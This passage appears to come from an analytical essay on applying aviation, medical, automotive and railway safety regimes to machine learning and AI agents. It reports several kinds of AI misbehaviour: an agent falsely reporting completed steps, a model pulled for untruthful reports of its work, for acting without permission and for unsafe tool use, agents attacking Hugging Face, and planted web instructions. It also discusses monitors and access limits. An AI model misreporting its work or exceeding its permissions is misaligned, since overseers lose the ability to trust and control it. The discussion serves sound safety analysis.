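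Six matches are more than luck would normally produce, but the features tend to occur together, so the matches are not six separate pieces of evidence. An industry with a few large firms tends to have few types of product, long service lives and customers who know what they are buying. Aircraft and railways have all of these features, so comparing them with cars and devices can't show which ones matter. The raters also already know which records are good, and someone who believed in slow change could rate SQLite's small, heavily tested updates as slow steps. Strict rules may also have produced some of the features, such as the small number of firms.

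### Whether culture and reputation did the work

Some people think the rules mostly recorded what careful firms were already doing. Clearfield and Tilcsik (2018), in *Why flying is safer than ever and what we can learn from it*, attribute aviation's safety record to smart management and design rather than strict government policy. They were responding to President Trump, who had claimed credit for a year without deaths on commercial passenger jets, and they pointed out that accidents had been falling for decades. That trend refutes his claim, but it is little evidence about whether rules that had also been in force for decades contributed to the decline.

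The National Research Council offers better support for this view. It found that some of DO-178B's elaborate procedures may not improve the software directly. In one survey, 59% of respondents said that MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors and another 12% said it never did. Yet the software had an excellent record, possibly because people who know that lives depend on their code become cautious, distrust their own intuition and welcome criticism.

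After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman praised the Shuttle's software group but found that the groups responsible for the booster rockets and main engines had gradually lowered their standards. Regulation can't explain the difference, because NASA ran all three groups and no outside regulator certified the Shuttle. Besides a good attitude, the software group had an independent team whose job was to find its errors, as the safety standards require for critical software. This team tried to break the programs as if it were a customer.

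Regulation may also be partly responsible for the culture in these industries. The National Research Council thinks that standards raise professional expectations and weed out less skilled engineers. An engineer at a large American computer company told the committee that managers who had to spend money on safety became more open to better practices in general, and somewhat less inclined to rush a product to market. If so, removing the rules might weaken the culture over time.

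Boeing shows how little rules can do when a company's culture weakens. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening came off a 737 MAX in flight, apparently because someone had left out the bolts. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, argues that regulators could never fully write down or audit the practices that made jets safe. They can demand closer scrutiny of new designs than of light modifications, but someone has to judge what counts as light. He believes that Boeing's managers used to make such judgements well, at some cost to profits, but now do so less often. He acknowledges that his evidence for a change of culture is a handful of failures.

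If he is right, the rules were not enough to keep Boeing careful. Reputation and liability were not enough either, even though Boeing had more to lose than almost any other manufacturer. Reputation is an especially weak safeguard where buyers can't judge safety. The National Research Council cites a study of American health plans in which customers relied more on other customers' ratings, which reflected things like waiting rooms and parking, than on measures of medical care. Airlines bought the 737 MAX even though they are far better informed than health plan customers.

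A better test would compare the same firms under different rules. The same carmakers sell in the United States and Europe, but only Europe requires approval before sale. If that requirement improves software, models sold in both markets should have fewer software defects than similar models sold only in the United States. Even this test would have a weakness, because a maker that wants to sell in Europe may already be more careful.

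## Machine learning under the existing safety rules

The safety rules for aircraft, medical devices, cars and railways were developed for software that people write line by line to meet written requirements. In machine learning, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights) until the model's answers fit a large set of examples. Engineers choose the examples and the form of the model, but nobody writes the rules that determine its answers.

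### What training breaks

Suppose a neural network has to find the runway in pictures from a camera on an aircraft's nose. The program that runs the network may be only a few hundred lines long. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by weights, adds up the results and repeats the process on the sums. An engineer can trace those lines to a requirement to do the arithmetic correctly. But whether the network recognises a wet runway at dusk depends on perhaps millions of weights, and no engineer can trace individual weights to a requirement to recognise it. The aircraft standard DO-178C covers data files that change a program's behaviour, but developers are expected to check the files' contents against requirements.

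Engineers learn almost nothing from code coverage about a program that runs a neural network. Apart from its loops, the program's only decision may be whether a sum is positive, because many networks pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero. The program makes that decision thousands of times for a single picture, with both outcomes, so one test can run every statement, take every branch and satisfy MC/DC. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer make the same point about coverage in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A network with random weights, which would find no runways, would reach the same coverage.

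The model's behaviour depends on its training examples, so a gap in them can become a fault. If none of the training pictures shows a runway under snow, the network may miss one even though every line of code is correct. Engineers look for such faults by testing the network on pictures it has not seen, but the result is only statistical. Suppose the FAA would allow the runway finder to fail once per 100,000 flight hours, its limit for a Major failure, and the camera takes ten pictures a second. If every wrong answer counted as a failure, the network could be wrong on only one picture in 3.6 billion. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would need about 11 billion independent pictures without an error. Designers therefore have to make the system tolerate single errors, for instance by comparing successive pictures, though this helps less when the same snow causes the same mistake in all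 of them.

### Aviation starts at the lower levels

The European aviation regulator EASA set out its approach in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. EASA wants applicants to provide "learning assurance", which means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the model works on data it has not seen. Applicants must define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and test on separate data. They must also show that the model behaves the same after they move it from the powerful training computers to the small computer on the aircraft.

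The paper admits models according to how they learn:

- In supervised learning, the examples come with the right answers, such as pictures on which someone has marked the runway. EASA accepts these models for software up to Level C, but not for Levels A and B.
- In unsupervised learning, the model looks for patterns in examples without answers. EASA accepts this only at Level D, because methods of showing compliance are less mature.
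- In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error from rewards. The 2024 paper left this for later.

EASA also sorts applications into AI levels by who makes the decisions, not by how bad a failure would be. At Level 1 the software helps a person decide, at Level 2 it can act while a person oversees it, and at Level 3 it has full authority. The paper covers only Levels 1 and 2.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, AI Level 3 and symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicitly stated knowledge). Comments closed on 12 August. mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that the proposal could also allow large language models, under strict limits on criticality. According to the post, a system that makes flying safer overall could have its assurance level lowered by one step, though never where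 a failure could be catastrophic. The FAA came to accept cheaper instruments in small aircraft by similar reasoning.

None of this is binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications, NPA 2025-07, partly to meet the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the specifications to the rules for each area of aviation.

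The FAA began with individual applications and plans to write general rules later. Its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" models, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" models, which keep changing in service. Initial approvals will cover only learned models. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe an early case. Collins replaced a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude with a small neural network. The function only advises the pilot, so it is Level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed in writing how this evidence would satisfy the existing regulations. The case shows that the FAA can approve a trained model at Level D, where a failure would do little harm.

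The two regulators are also helping to develop a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee limited the first issue to supervised models that stay fixed after training, at Level C or below, according to slides for an FAA meeting (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). If the safety analysis calls for a higher level, applicants can't use the standard. For air traffic systems on the ground, the draft's limit is one grade higher than the one in EASA's 2024 paper.

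The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. In autumn 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, and a report on reinforcement learning as due in June 2027.

The FAA worries that the draft focuses on how developers build a model and doesn't focus enough on the finished model. The agency wants applicants to state and demonstrate properties such as the model's expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. This would be a real change from DO-178C, because applicants would have to measure how often a trained model is wrong.

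### Cars, medical devices and railways

The car industry has two main documents, and neither sets a ceiling like aviation's. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to parts that use AI. Makers must derive safety requirements for the AI part, manage its data throughout its life and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. The AI part gets its ASIL from the usual hazard analysis, and the document does not bar any kind of model.

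UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists what the case must address, including the training data and how the maker will detect, once the vehicle is in service, that one of its assumptions was wrong. It sets no integrity levels or required tests, and it leaves the choice of model to the maker. Because both documents are voluntary in the United States and leave many decisions open, much depends on the carmaker's judgement.

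The FDA handles trained models through its ordinary routes to market. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted the devices that the agency had authorised by 5 December 2025. The agency had authorised most of them by comparison with an earlier device. The researchers could link only 34 to a registered trial, and only three of those trials measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. This finding concerns medical benefit, and a device can run reliably without helping patients. The search relied on device names and on trial numbers in FDA summaries, so it may have missed some studies.

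The FDA adapts to machine learning mainly through its power to approve a plan for changes in advance. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will retrain and test the model, and what risks the changes could bring. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. It can even approve changes that the software applies automatically, though EASA and the FAA do not yet accept such changes in aircraft. A competitor that compares its own product to the device must use the version the FDA reviewed, so a series of unreviewed changes cannot pass into later products.

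Such a plan is only as good as its test. Suppose a program flags strokes on brain scans, and the plan requires each new version to catch at least 270 of 300 known strokes, or 90%. A version with a true detection rate of 88% would still pass about one time in six. A company that keeps retraining until a version passes will eventually release one that falls short, so the plan must specify how often the company may try and when it must collect new test scans.

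The FDA stated in October 2023 that it had authorised no device that used generative AI or a large language model. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, it had authorised no generative AI device for that use. Its public list has not recorded what kind of model each device uses, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it has authorised generative AI in other areas.

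Railways have kept machine learning out of the systems that prevent collisions, such as interlockings and train protection, which still run conventional programs. EN 50128 graded the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Railways do use machine learning elsewhere, for example to predict when a set of points will need repair, and researchers are developing cameras to detect obstacles on the track.

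| Document | Status in late 2026 | Models it admits | Integrity levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Published in 2024, not binding | Supervised and unsupervised | Supervised up to Level C, unsupervised only Level D |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | Proposed in June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Stricter demands as criticality rises |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised | To follow in rules for each area |
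| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024, not binding | Models that stay fixed in service | Case by case, starting with low levels |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Supervised models that stay fixed | Up to Level C in aircraft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, voluntary | Any | ASIL from ISO 26262, with no ceiling |
| UL 4600 | In use, voluntary | Any | None set |
| FDA change plans | In use | Any, within the approved plan | No device class barred for its risk |
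| EN 50128 | Replaced by EN 50716 in 2023 | Advises against AI that corrects faults | SIL 1 to SIL 4 |

### A learned part with a conventional monitor

Designers who want to use a trained model where failure could kill people often add a simple, conventional program that checks the model's output and can override it. The brake controller that limits the radar software's requests, described earlier, is one example. A self-driving train can work the same way, with a protection system that applies the brakes if the driving software lets the train go too fast.

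In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider it infeasible to understand a trained model well enough to rule out faults in advance. They therefore argue for putting as little trust as possible in the model and relying on the programs that guard it. Engineers have long handled bought-in software of unknown quality in much the same way.

Suppose the runway finder's network tells the autopilot how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centreline. Its worst plausible mistake is to take a parallel taxiway, 180 metres to one side, for the runway. To catch this, the monitor needs the runway's surveyed position and the aircraft's position from satellite navigation. If the offset calculated from these positions differs from the network's by more than a set tolerance, the monitor orders the aircraft to climb away and try again.

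Suppose also that the satellite position has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 metres, and that an airliner about 18 metres off the centre of a 45-metre-wide runway has a wheel at the edge. The monitor makes one comparison per approach.

| Tolerance | False alarms when the network is right | Chance of catching an 18-metre error | Chance of catching the taxiway error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 metres | 13% | 62% | Practically 100% |
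| 20 metres | 5% | 42% | Practically 100% |
| 30 metres | 0.3% | 12% | Practically 100% |

The monitor reliably prevents the landing on the taxiway but not the landing on the runway's edge. Tightening the tolerance catches more small errors, but with a 15-metre tolerance the aircraft would abandon about one good approach in eight. A satellite position accurate to 2 metres would solve both problems, because a tolerance of 6 metres would catch nearly every 18-metre error and rarely raise a false alarm. But a system with a position that accurate could guide the landing without the network. The airline may want the camera for airports where satellite signals are poor or jammed, and there the monitor's position data would be too poor to help.

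The override must also put the vehicle in a safe state. An airliner can usually abandon an approach and climb away, but if it needs 15 metres of height to stop descending, a warning from the monitor in the last few seconds before landing comes too late. A car on a motorway may have no equivalent manoeuvre.

Aircraft guidelines let designers split protection against a catastrophic hazard between two independent parts, one at Level A and the other no lower than Level C. A Level A monitor beside a Level C network appears to fit both that rule and EASA's ceiling for AI. EASA allows no reduction in level within the AI part, so the applicant would have to show that the monitor is separate from it. Heavy snow that hides the runway from the network's camera would not affect a monitor that uses a satellite receiver, but a surveying error in the runway's stored position could mislead both if the network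 also uses that position.

Many monitors face a harder problem because they need to perceive their surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car, whose guard needs the positions of other vehicles and can usually get them only from another trained model. Train protection has a similar limit, since it has data on speed restrictions but can't detect a fallen tree. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of guards that use different sensors and methods, with the simplest conventional programs at the end. The layers help only to the extent that they fail on different occasions, and Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs often fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the models also need careful training and testing, and they regard assured perception as an open research problem.

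### Software that AI writes

Code written by a language model is easier to fit into the existing rules than a language model running in the cockpit. DO-178C does not require a human author, and engineers can trace the code to requirements, review it and test it as they would any other code.

DO-178C requires a team to qualify a tool if it removes, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. DO-178C also sets the tool qualification level (TQL), and a companion standard, DO-330, describes the qualification work. The requirements for the strictest level, TQL-1, are close to those for Level A software.

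| What the tool does, if nobody verifies its output | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces code that flies | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and the team drops other steps because of it | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software and replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A language model that wrote the elevator program would need to be qualified to TQL-1 if nobody checked its output. Its makers would have to trace the model's behaviour to requirements, which they can't do for any trained model. The practical route is to verify everything it produces. EASA (2026) likewise told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone verifies its output fully and independently.

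Qualification also lapses when the tool or its setting changes. According to the summary of DO-330 in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), a team can reuse an unchanged tool in an unchanged setting, but must show that any new setting is equivalent. If the tool changes, the team must analyse the effects and redo the affected work. It would be hard to keep a language model qualified, even for a modest checking job, if its supplier updated it every few weeks.

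Car standards follow similar logic. Di Miscio and Saracino (2026), in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, describe an AI tool at the chipmaker Nvidia that reviews software requirements for errors, gaps and contradictions. It can flag a requirement but not edit it, and its findings can't be the only evidence that a requirement is adequate. They expect it to fall into the lowest class under ISO 26262, which needs no qualification, because engineers still review the requirements and later steps should catch what the tool misses. This is the developers' own assessment, and it depends on the engineers staying alert. Di Miscio and Saracino list complacency among the risks, and setting the tool to raise too many alarms instead of too few only partly reduces that risk.

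Checks on AI-written code find many problems to correct. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots to write programs for checksums, which detect corrupted data. He told them to comply fully with MISRA C++, a set of rules for avoiding risky features of C++, then counted the violations with a static analysis tool.

| Chatbot | Lines of code | Rule violations | Compiled? |
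|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 60 | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

None of the programs complied, and the one with the fewest violations did not compile. The most common violation, 44 of the 155, was an automatic conversion between signed and unsigned numbers, which can turn a negative number into a large positive one. But a violation is not necessarily a bug. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 came from a single line of sample data for a test, and when Umer pointed out one of the others, ChatGPT corrected it. The study used one prompt and models that have since been replaced, and it did not compare their code with code written by human programmers.

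The result is mildly reassuring about the existing rules, since an ordinary tool found all of these violations. A misread requirement is harder to catch, because code can follow every style rule and still do the wrong thing. DO-178C guards against this by separating programmers from testers, but a team loses that protection if it uses the same model for both jobs. Using a different company's model may not be enough, because the AI-written versions in the 2026 repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed on the same inputs.

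## Could these regimes apply to general-purpose AI agents?

Aviation regulators so far accept trained models mainly where a failure does limited harm and the model stays fixed after approval. General-purpose AI agents run on much larger models that their makers replace often, and users choose the tasks. The case for applying these regimes to agents therefore depends on whether agents share the features associated with good safety records in other fields, and whether anyone could gather the evidence a strict regime would require.

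### Which features agents share

Engineers can write down the purpose of a railway interlocking, but a general-purpose agent has whatever purpose its user gives it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe systems ranging from those in which AI only perceives the surroundings to those in which it does everything. Agents are near the latter end because people use them for almost any work done at a computer. This makes correct results hard to specify or check. Some tasks have clear requirements, such as a flight booking that must match the traveller's dates or a program that must pass its tests, but nobody can write a complete test for a good reply to an angry customer. Prohibitions are easier to write, though models follow them inconsistently. *Bounding the Black Box* cites tests in which leading language models switched between refusing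 and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after trivial changes in wording or format.

Whoever deploys an agent can narrow its operating domain, even if the maker of the underlying model can't. An online shop might limit an agent to reading orders, messaging customers and paying refunds. An agent with a web browser and a company credit card has no such boundary, so it may come across any page, any seller and any instruction that a stranger has planted on a page.

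People notice some agent failures at once, such as a deleted database, but an agent's own report can conceal others. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that carries out only the first and last of five steps and reports that it completed them all. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Tracing a failure to an agent can also take time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.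 That is fast compared with the Therac-25 investigations, but Hugging Face is a software company and so better placed than most victims to notice an intrusion.

Agents change much faster than aircraft. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after launching the model it was meant to follow. SQLite shows that software can change often and stay reliable if developers can rerun thorough tests each time, but no set of tests covers an open-ended agent as well as SQLite's tests cover a database. Researchers have also paid little attention to how long evidence about an agent stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating agents by main subject, placing 105 under how agents behave and only 14 under validity over time. These counts don't measure the quality of the research.

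A few companies train the most capable models, much as a few companies make aircraft. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, estimates that models anyone can download are only 3 to 12 months behind. Thousands of firms can build agents on either kind of model. A regime could keep incompetent firms out of model making much more easily than out of agent building.

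Liability is also harder to assign when many parties are involved. If the shop's agent pays a refund to a thief, the fault may lie with the model, the shop's instructions, the payment software or the company that connected them. The Singapore Consensus describes responsibility as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. The European Union's new product liability rules may help some victims. But in other industries, liability did not clearly separate the strong records from the weak ones, so its absence may matter less than the vagueness of the agent's purpose.

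Stopping an agent does not always leave things in a safe state. Suppose an agent moves 1,000 customer records to a new system, deleting each old copy as it goes. If someone stops it after 400, neither system has all the records. A designer can avoid this by making the whole change take effect at the end or not at all, as SQLite does. But this method can't undo an email already sent or a file already published.

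In most of the world, no authority can keep an agent off the market for being unreliable. Developers sometimes hold back their own products, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. That model's faults included pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The decision shows that a developer's tests can reveal serious faults before release and that the developer will sometimes act on them. But the decision was voluntary, and a competitor with the same test results could have released its model.

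Every industry with a strong record had experienced makers, a clear purpose and visible failures. Agents, like cars and medical devices, have each of these only in part.

### How many tasks a clean record needs

Suppose a regulator wanted evidence that an agent causes harm on fewer than one task in a million. By the 3/r rule, that takes about three million representative tasks without a harmful failure. Agents are easier to test this way than aircraft because a company can run thousands of copies at once. A service that handles a million tasks a day would reach three million in three days.

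Somebody has to judge every result before release. At five minutes per task, checking three million tasks takes 250,000 hours, or about 140 person-years. Other AI systems could do most of the checking, but they may share the agent's blind spots, just as the AI-written versions of Knight and Leveson's program shared blind spots with each other.

After release, users supply the tasks, but they don't notice or report every harmful failure. If they report only one in 20, each task provides a twentieth as much evidence. The table shows how many tasks it takes to support the claim at 95% confidence.

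| What happens during the count | Tasks needed | Time at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful failures, and users would report every one | 3 million | 3 days |
| One harmful failure | 4.7 million | 5 days |
| Three harmful failures | 7.8 million | 8 days |
| No reported failures, but users report only half | 6 million | 6 days |
| No reported failures, but users report one in 20 | 60 million | 60 days |

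The last row is the most troubling, because the company does not know what share of failures users report. A customer who never received a refund will probably complain, but one who received someone else's may not. Sixty days is also longer than the time between some releases. Retraining a model, unlike changing one isolated part of an aircraft program, can alter any of its answers, so nobody can easily show which evidence still applies.

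The tasks an agent is given also change, which can change its rate of harm even when the model stays the same. Suppose an agent never causes harm on ordinary office work but does so on one payment in 10,000. If payments make up 1% of its tasks, its overall rate is one in a million. If users come to trust it and payments rise to 20%, the rate becomes one in 50,000. A company can reduce this problem by counting each kind of task separately, but it then needs three million tasks of each kind.

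The rule also assumes that failures are independent. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a misleading web page that many agents read could cause thousands of failures in an afternoon. Three million tasks completed before the page appeared would not have revealed that risk.

The argument that software may contain no dangerous faults cannot be used for AI agents either, because nobody has grounds to be confident that a large language model is fault-free.

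Statistical testing is still useful despite these problems. Three million well-checked tasks would be far better evidence than the benchmark scores that companies publish now. For mistakes that people can easily correct, a limit of one failure in 10,000 tasks might be enough, and testing it would take only 30,000 tasks. But at a million tasks a day, a limit of one in a million would still allow about one harmful failure every day. Society would want a much lower limit for the gravest harms. Testing a limit of one in a billion would take three billion tasks, or more than eight years at that rate.

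### A proposal to certify AI by sampling

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a way for regulators to certify AI systems without examining how they work inside. An authority publicly sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies, and the developer tests whether the system stays below that rate. To test a network that detects pedestrians, for example, testers take pictures it classified correctly and add many small disturbances to each, such as glare or noise. They record the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each altered picture. If the scores for a picture follow a bell curve, the testers can estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so during the test. They average these estimates over all the pictures and add a margin for error.

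Because the test is automatic, the developer can repeat it after every update. Natan Levy and Gadi Perl's proposal requires retesting whenever a system changes materially, so they accept that evidence about one model doesn't carry over to the next. The proposal also requires the authority to decide publicly how much risk is tolerable. They say no major AI law sets a numerical limit.

The method works better for common failures than for rare ones. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the margin of error, and keeping that margin no larger than the permitted failure rate δ requires about 2.3/δ² samples at 99% confidence. For a permitted rate of one in a million, that is 2.3 trillion pictures. Counting failures directly would require 4.6 million pictures, if none failed.

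The bell-curve assumption also often fails for language models. In one experiment with random typing errors, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That is impressive for models that were right about 94% of the time, but 0.17 points is 1,700 times one in a million. The method also starts from inputs the system already handles correctly, so it measures whether small disturbances upset a right answer and leaves out inputs the system got wrong from the start.

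An agent produces a chain of actions instead of choosing among fixed categories as a camera system does, so the regulator would first have to define which chains count as failures. Levy and Perl present their braking example only as a proof of concept. They also exclude deliberate attacks, which agents that read web pages and email will face.

### Whether better instructions could replace requirements

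Zietsman proposes applying aviation's discipline to the documents that instruct agents, such as a company's standing instructions, rather than to the model. These are fixed texts that anyone can inspect. He wants each one to state what success looks like, how someone will check it, what the agent must not do and when the document expires. An old document would lose its authority unless its owner showed that it still fitted the circumstances. Zietsman reports that 37% of the documents in his companion study fell below the required quality.

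Zietsman set that threshold himself, and his paper promotes his own framework for meeting it. Clear instructions take little effort to write and surely help, especially if they include an expiry date, since a model update can change how an agent interprets the same words. But aviation's experience supports only part of the argument, because nothing ties an agent to its instructions the way DO-178C ties code to requirements. Requirements can also be wrong even when the documents are completely linked, as the 737 MAX showed.

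### Safety cases for frontier AI

Safety cases appeal to developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, partly because they do not need the line-by-line requirements that agents lack. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the case holds. The scope could be a public release in which many people use the system in open-ended ways. Anthropic published early sketches of such cases. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, but hoped for a clear argument that ideally limits the probability of a catastrophe.

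Both the method and its use for AI have critics. *Safety cases for frontier AI* itself reports the objection that safety cases can create false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and to review. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design, let it influence their choices and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues find that researchers working on frontier AI mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release, and conclude that it is if testers cannot find a problem. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout development and not just because they passed their tests.

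They also object to particular examples, such as a published sketch in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested directly on test results, with no argument for why those tests were enough. Their criticism of the method is convincing, but they don't show that safety cases written their way prevent more accidents. Graydon and Holloway make a similar complaint about safety standards.

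OpenAI moved towards this advice on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

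*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process in OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, and it also pauses if a newly discovered problem undermines the case.

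The dissenting report resembles the independent checks that DO-178C requires, and the vetoes give a single worried executive real power. But everyone involved works for OpenAI, and Boeing's employees also knew about a danger that the FAA never heard about. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines covered training but not use inside or outside the company, the opposite of the gap that Feakins and colleagues criticised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company says that it has introduced safety cases and that the new requirements slow its releases.

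### Four ways to borrow from the regimes

A government could apply parts of aviation or railway regulation to the model, to each use of the model, to the limits on what an agent can access, or only to what happens after a failure.

| Option | Who would produce the evidence | What makes the evidence out of date | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assure the model | The few companies that train models | A new or retrained model | Hazards that depend on where people use it |
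| Assure each use | Every organisation that deploys an agent | A new model, new tools or new tasks | Individuals who use agents on their own |
| Assure the limits | The engineers who build the access controls | A change to the controls or the tools behind them | Harm through actions the limits permit |
| Borrow investigation, reporting and audit | Makers and deployers, with outside investigators | Little, because lessons accumulate | The first accident of each kind |

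Assuring the model is attractive because one assessment serves millions of users, just as one certified program serves a whole fleet. It also suits hazards that are much the same everywhere, such as help with making a biological weapon. But aviation authorities don't certify software on its own, because hazards arise in the aircraft and its surroundings. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides the traditional process into eight steps. The first five describe the environment, state what the system must do, find the hazards, set safety requirements and check that these deal with the hazards. The maker of a general-purpose model can't do them properly, because it doesn't know the application. The next two, specifying how the system works and verifying it, are difficult because nobody fully understands how a trained model reaches its answers. The last is the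 overall assurance case, which depends on the others.

Bloomfield and Rushby found that the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they examined relied on weak checks, such as asking testers to provoke bad behaviour, and on adjusting the model itself. They compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse. Even the "guaranteed safe AI" proposal, which calls for a world model, a formal safety specification and a verifier, explicitly covers only three of Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps.

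Model-level rules would also need something like an integrity level. OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds in late 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company whose model was about to cross one would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. These thresholds would depend on how capable the model is, whereas aircraft levels depend on how bad a failure would be. The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

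Assuring an agent separately for each use restores the missing context. An agent that books hospital appointments poses different hazards from one that suggests drug doses, and hospitals already have a medical regulator. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach and want policy to concentrate on the deployed system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) also supports safety cases for whole systems, and warns that human oversight can fail when staff don't feel safe to disagree with the software. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) proposes that sector authorities judge particular uses, such as planning a ship's voyage, while AI regulators deal with dangers that cross sectors, such as influence on elections.

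Deployers often can't see inside the models they buy. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) points out that established assurance methods assume a known context, while general-purpose models are already used in clinical assistants and driving systems. If 10,000 organisations each spent two engineer-weeks rechecking their agent after a model update, that single update would take about 450 person-years of work. This option therefore suits hospitals, banks and power stations better than offices, and it doesn't help a person who tells an agent to tidy up a laptop.

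Assuring the limits avoids both problems, because the limits can be ordinary software. This is the monitored design that aircraft and car makers use around trained models. Bellay and colleagues make a related proposal based on how industries manage human error. Because pilots and mechanics make mistakes, these industries design the surrounding system to prevent errors or reduce the damage. Bellay and colleagues would do the same for agents by restricting the information agents receive, the commands they can give and the form those commands take.

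Suppose the shop's payment program accepts a refund requested by an agent only if it is $50 or less, goes to the card that paid for the order, and is among the first 200 that day. The shop can then lose at most $10,000 a day through refunds, whatever the model does. Engineers can write those three rules as requirements, trace them to code and test them to MC/DC. This evidence does not depend on how often the model fails, so it stays valid when the shop changes models.

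The limits have to be independent of the agent. If the agent can edit the order records that the payment program checks, it can make a wrong refund look right. Two permitted actions can also combine to cause harm, as when an agent that is allowed to read the customer list and send messages sends the list to a stranger. Bellay and colleagues add that an agent may misunderstand its tools, and give the hypothetical example of a command labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon.

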